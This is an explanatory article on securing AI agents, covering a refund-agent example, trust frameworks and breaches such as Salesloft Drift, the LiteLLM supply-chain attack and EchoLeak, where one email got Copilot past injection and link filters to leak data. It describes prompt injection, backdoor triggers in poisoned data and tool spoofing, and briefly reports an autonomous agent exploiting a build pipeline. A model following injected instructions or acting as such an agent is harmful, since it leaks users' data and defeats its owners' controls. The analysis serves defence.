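# Can One Framework Secure a Whole AI System, and Why Is There No Common Trust Framework for AI Agents?

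## What has to be secured in an AI system, and what a trust framework is

An AI system is software built around a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules someone wrote. AI security means keeping attackers from stealing such a system, breaking it or turning it against its owner. This has become harder since companies began connecting models to customer files, payment systems and the open internet, and letting them act on what they find there. It is no longer obvious that one set of safeguards can cover everything in a company that an attacker might reach. And when one company's software sends a request to another company, the second has no agreed way of deciding whether to believe it.

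Both problems concern AI agents, which are systems that use a model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools, such as a database search or a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task a user has set in plain language.

### A refund agent and its four layers

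For example, an online furniture shop might use an AI agent for customer service. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photo. The agent looks up the order in the shop's customer records and sends the complaint and the record to a language model hosted by another company. The model proposes a $40 refund, and the agent issues it through the payment system. Everything except the model runs on servers that the shop rents from a cloud provider.

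An attacker can get at the shop's agent through four layers: data, model, APIs and infrastructure.

The data layer holds the customer records, the help pages and refund policy that the agent consults, and the text that the model's maker trained it on. The typical attack on this layer is poisoning. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct poisoning, where someone alters the dataset, from indirect poisoning, where someone contaminates a source that the dataset will later draw on. False information in a public help article has already turned up in a language model's answers this way. The shop's attacker might only need to edit one line in the refund policy, without touching the training data.

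The core of the model layer is the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Because the shop only rents access, the hosting company holds the file. A thief would have to break in there or send the model enough queries to reconstruct it from the answers, which is why Google advises limiting the rate of queries. Theft would deprive the hosting company of an expensive product and put the shop at risk, because the thief could test complaints on a private copy until one reliably produced a refund.

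The agent issues refunds through an API, the interface through which one program calls another. To show that it may do so, it presents an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder call the API within stated limits. Many of these are "bearer" tokens, which anyone holding them can use. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a bearer token does not prove who is presenting it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who steals the refund token can call the API directly, without going through the AI.

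Infrastructure means the servers, storage and networks, along with the software libraries that run on them. The typical attack is to take over a server. According to Google, a flaw in the code that opens images can let an attacker run programs on the machines that use the model. This is a risk for the shop because it lets strangers upload photos. From a server they have taken over, the attacker may be able to read the customer records, copy the refund token and rewrite the agent's instructions.

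Google's division has "application" in place of the APIs listed above, and counts insecure API connections among the application's risks. No division is perfectly clean, and the best-known attack on language models, prompt injection, involves both the data and the model. The attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system will later process. A dishonest customer could put the same kind of text in a complaint about a lamp.

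### The argument for covering the whole system

The case for end-to-end security rests on three premises.

1. Attackers choose where to enter.
2. The layers depend on one another, so a breach of one can become a breach of the rest.
3. A team that guards one layer does not see what happens in the others.

If all three hold, then strong protection for one layer buys little, and somebody has to look at the system as a whole.

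Few people would dispute the first premise. Even if the shop encrypts its customer records heavily, an attacker who finds the refund token in a log file can still use the token.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an organisation uses an agent to sort customer-support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier, does not review the component's privileges properly, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, the attacker can reach account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.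 The scenario is invented, but each mistake in it is familiar, and the damage comes from their combination. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) similarly concludes that classical software flaws amplify the threats specific to AI, and that most AI security research has neglected the software around the model.

The third premise has thinner support. Google observes that even within one organisation, different teams usually train the model and build the application. A Check Point survey, summarised in TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*, found that 44% of organisations named the security chief or security team as primarily accountable for AI risk, 40% a cross-functional committee and 36% the IT leadership. The shares total more than 100%, so some respondents must have named more than one. This shows divided responsibility, which is not quite the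 same as blindness, and Check Point sells security products. Still, the shop example shows how the blindness could arise. If a poisoned refund policy leads the agent to overpay, the people watching the API see a valid token and a well-formed request, while the hosting company sees an ordinary question with an ordinary answer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly notes that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the audit trail looks legitimate and detection takes longer.

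Even so, the three premises do not establish that the shop needs a single framework. That would require a fourth premise, that one list of safeguards is the right way to get the overall view. The agencies call component-by-component analysis "insufficient", but they recommend replacing it with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of looking for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system, including people. A company could use that method and keep its existing lists.

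### The view that this is mostly ordinary security

In the same guidance, the six agencies tell organisations not to treat AI security as a separate discipline. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". These systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. On this view, the shop should extend its existing security programme. It should give each component only the access its job requires (the principle of least privilege), monitor what the agent does, and have a plan for when something goes wrong.

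Two studies give decent evidence for this. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports on IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which covered 602 companies. Among those with an AI-related incident, 92% had inadequate access controls. Attackers got into about one in five of these companies through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service, and it made almost no difference whether the company ran an open-source or a proprietary model. The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because poor access control may be nearly as common among companies that had no incident. Still, the general picture fits other research. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by a group from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, sorts eleven real attacks on agents by the long-established security principles they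 violated, and finds that every attack violated at least two.

Prompt injection poses a problem for the ordinary view. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Engineers solved SQL injection with a way of sending queries that makes it impossible for the database to treat the user's text as a command. David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models. A model has no separate categories for instructions and data; it processes both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filtering can make an injection less likely to work, but they cannot rule it out.

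Ordinary engineering can still limit the damage. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. A few lines of conventional code at the shop could reject any refund larger than the price paid, or any second refund on the same order, whatever the model proposes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises this idea, arguing that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and put a "reference monitor" between it and the world to check every action against a policy before it happens.

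Writing that policy can be hard, however. The maker of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task can change with each instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment on one issue in a software project, and then to summarise the same issue. The first task requires permission to write in a single comment box, and the second requires no writing at all. The system has to work out this change from plain language, when the agent may already have read text written by strangers. Letting another model decide does not remove the difficulty. The same researchers consider a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. An attacker can keep trying, so a fraudster who sends the shop a thousand bogus complaints would still get about ten refunds.

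The ordinary view is probably right about where most of the shop's effort should go. It is wrong only if it means that no new problem remains, because one does, and it affects the shop's decision to pay out money.

### Control frameworks, protocols and trust frameworks

The dispute over end-to-end coverage is about control frameworks. A control is a specific safeguard, such as encrypting the customer records or capping refunds. A control framework is a structured list of risks and controls that an organisation applies to its own systems. Industry groups and governments have published several, and the shop could adopt one without anyone's permission.

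Now suppose the complaint about the lamp comes from the customer's own AI assistant, made by a company the shop has never dealt with. The assistant tells the shop's agent that it represents the customer and asks for the $40 to go to a new bank account.

The two programs need a protocol, a technical rule for how programs exchange messages. A protocol can ensure that the request arrives intact and in a form the shop's agent can process, but not that the request is legitimate. Before it pays, the shop would want to know whether the customer authorised the assistant to redirect money or perhaps only to track parcels. This is a question of delegation, which means passing some of one's authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on to another. The shop might also ask for attestation, signed evidence of what software or hardware is running, which another party can check. Attestation would help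 to show that the assistant is the unmodified product of its maker, but not that it is free of instructions picked up from a malicious web page. Someone also has to bear the loss if the request turns out to be fraudulent.

No control framework at the shop can settle these points, because the facts lie outside the shop. NIST describes the consumer case as the harder one because companies have little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may struggle to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has given it their password.

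A trust framework is meant for this situation. It is a set of shared specifications, rules, checks and liabilities that lets organisations rely on each other's claims. The idea comes from online identity, where it allows a person to log in to many services with one account. The NIST report *Developing Trust Frameworks to Support Identity Federations* (Temoshok and Abruzzi, 2018) calls the organisation that accepts someone else's claim the relying party, which in the lamp case is the shop. The report divides a trust framework into four components. System rules set out who does what, such as how carefully a provider must verify a person before issuing a credential. A legal structure, usually a contract, binds the members to those rules and allocates liability. The third component is a way of establishing that members conform, from self-assessment to an outside audit, and the fourth is a way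 of showing others that they do, such as a public registry or a digital certificate. Protocols are the last of seven topics under system rules, so even a perfect protocol would supply only a small part of a trust framework.

They compare a trust framework to the debit card system. People put a card into an unfamiliar cash machine because long experience has taught them to expect that the transaction will work and that established rules will apply if it doesn't. Without a shared framework, every pair of organisations would have to negotiate its own agreement. This quickly becomes unmanageable, since a hundred companies would need 4,950 agreements.

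The Kantara Initiative's *What is a Trust Framework?* allows a framework to rest on regulations and other commitments as well as contracts between members, provided that they let one party rely on another's assertions. The UK government's *UK digital identity and attributes trust framework gamma (0.4)* is a set of rules that an organisation follows to have its identity service certified as trustworthy under the government's scheme. But these frameworks were developed around the identity of people and of the services that vouch for them. An assistant that asks for a refund raises questions that a login hardly does, such as how much authority the customer has given it and whether it is still doing what the customer asked.

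The two questions, whether one framework can secure a whole AI system and why there is no common trust framework for agents, are therefore separate. A shop that secured all four layers flawlessly would still have to guess whether to trust the stranger's assistant, or turn it away. A thief could still find the refund token in a log file even if every shop and every assistant maker joined a trust framework. The questions overlap at the conformance checks, because an auditor who certifies the assistant's maker needs a list of controls to audit against, and a certificate is of little use if attackers have already taken over the server behind it.

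## Breaches that crossed from one layer to another

The case for end-to-end security assumes that a breach in one layer can spread to the others. Three well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 test that assumption. Thieves took customer records through an AI chat product called Drift, attackers planted malicious code in an AI library called LiteLLM, and researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data. The assumption holds up well in all three, but it is much less clear that a single framework would have stopped any of them.

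### Salesloft Drift: hundreds of keys in one place

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. It works best with access to a company's customer records, which many companies keep with the cloud provider Salesforce. Those companies gave Drift access tokens for their Salesforce accounts, and Drift stored the tokens in its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment.

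The attack began on GitHub, a service where companies store source code. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account there from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and spent months exploring, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts to 8–18 August. On 9 August the thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft.

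The attackers moved from infrastructure (the code store and the servers) to the API layer (the tokens) and then to data. They probably meant to go further, because they searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, which people paste into support tickets. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. The attackers didn't need to touch the model, so the same attack would have worked if Drift had been a calendar plug-in with no AI in it.

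The usual figure of 700 victim companies is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and one of its analysts later told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. But CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts the identity company Okta among the 700, and Okta lost nothing. When that article was published, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed their involvement. The attackers claimed to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, TechRadar reported, but nobody has confirmed this. Okta's investigators suspect that one automated script tried all the tokens in a single sweep, and few companies had the control that protected Okta, so the number that lost data is probably in the hundreds.

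Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a fixed range of internet addresses. The attackers tried to use the token from outside that range, and Salesforce rejected the attempt. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits this restriction above every other control. The security company Zscaler faced the same attackers in the same weeks without it, and lost customers' names, contact details and licensing information, along with the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had left the token active until a planned retirement at the end of August.

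Other customers could have done the same. Salesforce offers the setting, and Drift's address range was available before the attack, as Okta pointed out in *First Drift, now Gainsight*, which it wrote after a similar attack through another vendor. The obstacle was the tedious setup, which Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop takes days or weeks of testing. He also said that many cloud services do not offer such restrictions at all. Even where they are in place, they might not stop requests sent from inside Drift's AWS environment, which the thieves had already entered, because those requests could come from a permitted address. Okta did not have to face this problem. It also recommends binding each token to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere, though it sells products that do this.

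Another framework might not have helped Salesloft, which already followed two. Its *Security & Compliance* page advertises yearly SOC 2 examinations, in which an outside audit firm tests a company's security controls, and certification to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. *Commitment to Customer Security* (BrynjaHill, 2025) lists the controls that Salesloft added after the breach: keeping passwords and keys out of its source code, rotating them frequently, and closing the routes into its code store that bypassed single sign-on. Security teams have known about all of these controls for years. The list does not prove that their absence let the attackers in, and when CyberScoop reported on the case, Salesloft had not explained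 how the attackers reached its GitHub account. But Salesloft very probably already had a document telling it to protect its keys.

A framework at Salesloft could not have covered the address restriction or the cancelling of unused tokens, because both were the customer's responsibility. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) analyses the incident as a violation of the "clean source principle", the rule that anything a system depends on for its security should be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. A company that gave Drift a token made its own customer records depend on the security of Salesloft's GitHub account. Zscaler could have adopted an excellent AI framework for its own systems and still lost the data if it overlooked that one token.

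### LiteLLM: a security scanner as the way in

LiteLLM is middleware, software that sits between other programs, and gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. It often runs on machines that hold valuable keys because it passes requests to paid services. In March 2026, attackers turned it into a tool for stealing those keys.

They got there through Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build process in late February and took a privileged token. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access remained. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to publish malicious versions of the scanner.

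LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three mistakes that let the malicious scanner do damage (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

- The pipeline did not "pin" Trivy to a particular version, so it could install a new and malicious one without anyone deciding to.
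- All steps in the pipeline shared one environment, so a scanner that only needed to read code could also read the credentials for publishing releases.
- Those credentials were long-lived, so whoever copied them could use them later from anywhere.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that LiteLLM does not own. Many victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM but got it as a component of other software, such as an agent framework. In the second version, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

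LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits the downloads better. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installs, even if every one had fetched a malicious version. A bug in the malware crashed machines, and a researcher at the company FutureSearch traced the crash to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the exposure might have lasted longer.

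Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, confirmed a security incident tied to LiteLLM that may have exposed company and user data. In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers, and unconfirmed reports claimed that the attackers had also reached datasets belonging to its customers. If those reports are right, a misconfiguration in a scanner's build process gave the attackers access, three companies later, to the data layer of some leading AI models.

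The wider campaign was serious, but LiteLLM accounts for only a small part of the largest number in circulation, SOCRadar's count of more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar matched captured files to these organisations and put the figure in a headline about LiteLLM. In the 2,188 records that it analysed closely, however, 95% of the organisations had appeared before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Their secrets most likely leaked through Trivy directly. SOCRadar also describes these as potential exposures rather than confirmed compromises.

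As with Drift, an ordinary control protected some users of the same product. LiteLLM's official packaged image pins the exact version of each component, so customers who ran it never received the malicious code. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetch the latest version each time. It recommends pinning, together with a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the past three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious releases, but it can also delay urgent security fixes, and somebody still has to find the malware during the wait. If every user waited, no crash on a user's machine would reveal the malware in the first few hours, and detection would depend almost entirely on the researchers who scan new packages.

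LiteLLM also advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification at the time. TechInformed describes a public dispute over Delve, the compliance company that reportedly handled LiteLLM's certification. Delve denies faking evidence and says independent auditors issue the final reports. LiteLLM has since said it will seek recertification through a different company and independent auditors. Because that dispute is unresolved, the case is poor evidence about what a sound certificate is worth. The three mistakes in the pipeline are better evidence, because each has a standard fix and LiteLLM began applying all three within days.

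Scanning components for known flaws is a recommended security control. LiteLLM did it, and the attackers got in through the scanner. A framework that called for scanning but not for isolating the scanner would have left the company just as exposed.

### EchoLeak: controls in place, and still a leak

Drift's customers and LiteLLM's developers had not applied well-known controls. EchoLeak is harder to explain by missing controls, because Microsoft had built defences against this kind of attack.

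Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, chats and company documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make it disclose this material by sending one email containing instructions for the model. When Copilot read the email while working on another task, the model could follow those instructions, collect private data and put it in a web address. A request to that address would send the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this flaw, named EchoLeak, "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

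The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

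EchoLeak crossed layers in a different way from the other two. The attacker's text entered as data in an email, and the model followed it as instructions. Data that the attacker had no right to see then left through an ordinary web request. Nobody stole a token or broke into a server. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the single email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and then got around a filter meant to remove suspicious links.

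Microsoft already had a classifier built to catch prompt injection, so it didn't need a framework to know the risk was serious. A framework would probably not have identified the particular gap in the link filter, which Aim Labs found through adversarial testing.

Under a known design principle, a system should not combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, notes that a dozen products had already shown variants of the same attack. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents it. But an office assistant is of little use if it cannot read private files or outside email, so Microsoft had to block every way of sending data out and missed one.

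### Where this leaves prompt injection

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but the fix closed only one route and left the underlying weakness in place. David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a complete fix may never exist. That is a judgement about current language models rather than a proof. A future kind of model might not have this weakness, but nobody designing a system today can count on that.

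David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but they cannot fully fix a language model, so he argues that they should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

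One rule he finds attractively simple, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. At the furniture shop, an agent reading a complaint could then do only what the customer could do alone, such as look up that customer's own order and request a refund. The rule suits the shop quite well. It would also have stopped EchoLeak, but it would make Copilot much less useful, since Copilot would lose access to the company's files whenever it read a stranger's email.

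Other defences only make an attack less likely to succeed. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to prioritise their real instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He puts more weight on monitoring, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

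He also draws a comparison with SQL injection, which appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after databases had become part of most websites and few of those sites were protected against it. Better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he fears a similar wave of breaches.

### The arithmetic of adding controls

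In Microsoft's row of safeguards, the protection each extra safeguard adds depends on how it relates to the others. The numbers that follow are invented to show the structure and are not estimates for a real system.

Suppose an attacker must pass four safeguards in a row, and each misses 10% of attacks. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that getting past one safeguard makes it no easier to get past the next. The chance of passing all four is

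0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. A fifth safeguard of the same quality would cut this to 1 in 100,000. If real defences worked like this, the sensible policy would be to keep adding them.

Now add a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Here it defeats all four. The attacker succeeds if that fault occurs, and otherwise still has the old 1 in 10,000 chance:

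0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0201.

The result is about 2%, about 200 times worse than before. Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only from 2.01% to 2.001%, while halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to about 1%.

LiteLLM's pipeline had a shared fault. It kept the publishing credentials for several registries in the same environment, so one compromised scanner could read them all. With Drift, hundreds of customers had sent Salesloft security questionnaires, but these were not independent checks because they all went to the same company. If Salesloft was unaware of a weakness, every customer would have received the same reassuring answer.

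Prompt injection undermines independence in another way. A figure like 10% describes how a safeguard performs on some collection of attacks, but a real attacker does not pick an email at random from that collection. An attacker who can test and revise will keep working on one email until it passes both the classifier and the link filter. Using several filters is still worthwhile because each makes the attack harder and gives the defender another chance to notice it, but it doesn't justify the 1 in 10,000 figure.

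In the last structure, which has no row in the table, the four layers are alternative entrances, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose each is open 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four are closed is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so at least one is open about 18.5% of the time.

An extra control at one entrance does little here, because the attacker can use another. Sealing one of the four completely reduces the overall risk only from 18.5% to 14.3%, while halving the risk at all four reduces it to 9.6%. This is the best argument for looking at the whole system, but it doesn't mean that one product or one team should guard every entrance, since a shared fault could open them all at once.

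Real systems mix these structures, and different routes often converge on the same final step. Putting a check at that step takes less work than securing every entrance. Suppose that every attack on the shop must end in a call to the payment system, and that a check there misses 10% of bad refunds, whichever way the attacker came in. The 18.5% then falls to about 1.9%. A cap on refunds could be that check, but only if the payment system enforces it. A thief with a stolen refund token would bypass a cap in the agent's own code. Okta's address restriction worked because Salesforce applied it where the stolen token had to be used, regardless of how the thieves had got the token.

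## Industry frameworks that claim to cover every layer

A control framework lists the ways into a system and the safeguards that belong at each, which should make oversights like those of Drift's customers rarer. Technology companies and industry groups have published several for AI, and some say theirs cover everything from the training data to the finished application. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is the most useful to examine closely because Google publishes the framework's list of risks, its controls and the links between them.

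### Google's map of risks

Google released SAIF in 2023 as a public version of the framework it used for its own AI. The framework starts with six broad aims, which Google calls "core elements", such as extending existing security foundations to AI and automating defences. These are too general to help the furniture shop decide anything, but the risk map is more useful.

Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides the map into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. Ordinary software already has code, infrastructure and an application, and AI adds data, training and the model. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks and gives three locations for each: where the risk enters the system ("introduced"), where somebody could notice it ("exposed") and where somebody can reduce it ("mitigated").

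Sometimes the three locations coincide. When a thief copies a model by collecting its answers, for example, the queries come in through the application, and its owner can both detect and limit them. In other cases the locations differ. An attacker might tamper with a software library that a company uses for training, and the company may notice nothing until the finished model behaves oddly. The fix is to tighten access to the infrastructure and record which code went into which model, which a team that watched only the finished model could not do.

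Google's *Risks* also assigns each risk to model creators, who train or develop models, to model consumers, who use models to build products, or to both. The furniture shop is a consumer, and the company that made its model is a creator. Four of the 15 risks fall to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. Google's *Controls* adds 24 safeguards in six groups. Four groups each cover one area of the map, and the other two, assurance (which includes attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) and governance, apply to all areas.

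### Data poisoning, step by step

Google lists three aims for someone who poisons training data: to make the model perform worse, to push its answers in one direction or to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, a fraudster might want a shop's model to recommend a full refund whenever a complaint contains the phrase "blue heron". Google's development primer describes many ways to carry out such an attack.

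- The fraudster could publish web pages that pair the phrase with approved refunds, and wait for the model's maker to collect them. Researchers have shown that polluting popular training sources this way costs very little.
- While the maker cleans the data, a dishonest employee could label fraudulent complaints as genuine. A bug in an automatic labelling program can do the same harm with no attacker at all.
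- People rate a model's answers during development, and the maker trains the model further on those ratings. A dishonest rater could reward the wrong answers.
- Someone with a leaked credential could edit the dataset in storage, which would affect every model the maker later trained on it.
- Training code with access to more data than it needs could alter that data silently. Google calls this "exceedingly difficult to detect".

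The maker might notice the problem while filtering the data, while evaluating the model, or only after customers are using it. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model would pass its evaluation unless someone happened to test the trigger phrase.

Google lists five controls against poisoning. Sanitising the training data means finding and removing bad examples. Access controls limit who can change the data, and integrity checks, such as cryptographic signatures, reveal changes made despite those limits. Secure-by-default tools start with the safe settings switched on. The fifth control, an inventory of data, code and models, lets the maker work out which models learned from the bad data after an attack is discovered, but does not stop the attack.

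Only the first of these is one of Google's data controls, and the other four are infrastructure controls. The people who clean the dataset are therefore responsible for one of the five safeguards, and whoever runs the storage and training machines is probably responsible for the rest. If the two teams don't coordinate, someone can poison the dataset after it has been cleaned. A map shows that both teams are needed, which is an advantage over a separate list for each team.

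The map is less useful to the shop because Google assigns data poisoning to model creators alone and defines it in terms of training data. The refund policy that the shop's agent consults is not training data. Google's later material on agents does describe poisoning as the main security risk for this kind of reference content, but the entry for data poisoning still lists only creators. The four infrastructure controls apply to a consumer only "if storing models", which the shop does not do.

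The shop could still get some protection, because Google also lists poisoning as one cause of "rogue actions", its term for things an agent does that nobody intended. Google makes consumers responsible for that risk, and the controls for it (narrow permissions, approval by the user, checks on the model's output) would limit a bad refund, but none of them protects the policy document. A careful security manager would notice this gap, but one who filtered the risks by the shop's role would never see data poisoning on the list.

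### What Google added for agents, and what it gave away

Google's *Focus on Agents* adds four components to the map. The first takes in the user's instructions and other context, the second reasons and plans, the third coordinates memory, tools and reference content, and the fourth displays the answer. Google describes two risks for these components, sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions, both already among the 15. It lists three controls, all for consumers to apply: asking the user before the agent changes data or acts on the user's behalf, limiting the agent's permissions, and logging its actions, tool use and reasoning. Google marks only the logging as new.

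The detail is better than that short list suggests. Google warns, for example, that an agent can leak a secret by opening a web address that contains it, or through an image link in its answer. EchoLeak worked in much the same way. Google also wants permissions to be "contextual and dynamic", adapting to what the user has asked for. That is the right goal, but Christodorescu and colleagues found this problem very hard. Google suggests reference monitors as part of the solution and leaves readers to work out the policy.

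SAIF is no longer only Google's project. Google formed the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) with other companies, according to the training site Tutorials Dojo. The coalition started in 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body, and its founding members include Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cisco. *Google SAIF*, an unsigned reference page, reports that Google donated the risk map and its risk assessment to the coalition. Google's competitors have more reason to build on the map if Google can't change it alone. CoSAI has since expanded beyond risk lists by producing a paper on agent identity and hosting TRACE, a format for recording what an AI system ran.

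Google keeps a commercial interest in the original SAIF because it sells cloud services. Google Cloud offers guidance on implementing "technology-agnostic SAIF controls on Google Cloud". The controls are generic, and a company could apply them with another provider's products, but Google benefits if readers choose its products to implement them.

### The map and the three breaches

The breaches at Drift and LiteLLM and the EchoLeak flaw are a rough test of the map. The test favors the map, because anyone who already knows how an attack worked can usually find a line that covers it.

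The map covers EchoLeak best. It includes prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure and unchecked model output, and the agent material describes how the data got out. But Microsoft already had defences against much of this, so the map would have confirmed its priorities without revealing the missing filter rule.

In the Drift case, Google's framework counts Salesloft, which built a product around AI, as a model consumer. It has no role for a company like Zscaler, which bought a subscription and handed over a token but neither trained a model nor built the product. The framework does include a suitable control, "application access management", which means ensuring that only authorised users and endpoints can reach a resource. Okta's address restriction fits that description. But Google links the control only to overloading a model with queries and to copying a model through its answers,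 so someone who started from the risk of stolen customer records would not find it.

LiteLLM fits loosely under "insecure integrated component", a risk that includes flaws in libraries connected to a model. The only control specific to that risk is to restrict the permissions of agents and plugins, which would not have stopped code that ran whenever Python started. The company would have had to rely on the general controls that apply to every risk, such as vulnerability management.

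Google explains much of this in the primer, which assumes that traditional security practices (access control, network security, software supply chain security and the repair of known flaws) are already in place. This is a sensible way to keep the map readable, but it means that full coverage includes only the AI-specific part of each layer. The map leaves the ordinary part, which is where the thieves at Drift and LiteLLM got in, to whatever security programme the company already has.

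### Lists of controls and lists of attacks

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists creating AI security standards among the field's unfinished tasks. It says a standard should specify which components need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate in a given setting. SAIF is strong on the first two. It tells the shop to give its agent minimal permissions, but not how to judge whether the shop has done enough.

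The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gets closer to that question with its 2025 AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Each objective is a statement that an auditor can ask a company to prove. The Alliance links the objectives to other standards, including ISO 27001 and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company can reuse evidence from one audit in the next. Customers can use a matching questionnaire to ask suppliers about the same points. This would have suited the companies that sent Salesloft their own questionnaires, although a standard form does not make the answers more accurate. The Alliance also runs an assurance programme for cloud companies, so it benefits when more of them want an assessment.

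*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) organises attacks by what the attacker wants. It lists 19 of these objectives, with 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 subtechniques. The impersonation objective, for example, includes a subtechnique called "trusted agent spoofing", in which an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with a higher priority. An agent that tries to call the database then reaches the attacker instead. Separate lists cover 22 supply-chain threats, 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools) and 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice.

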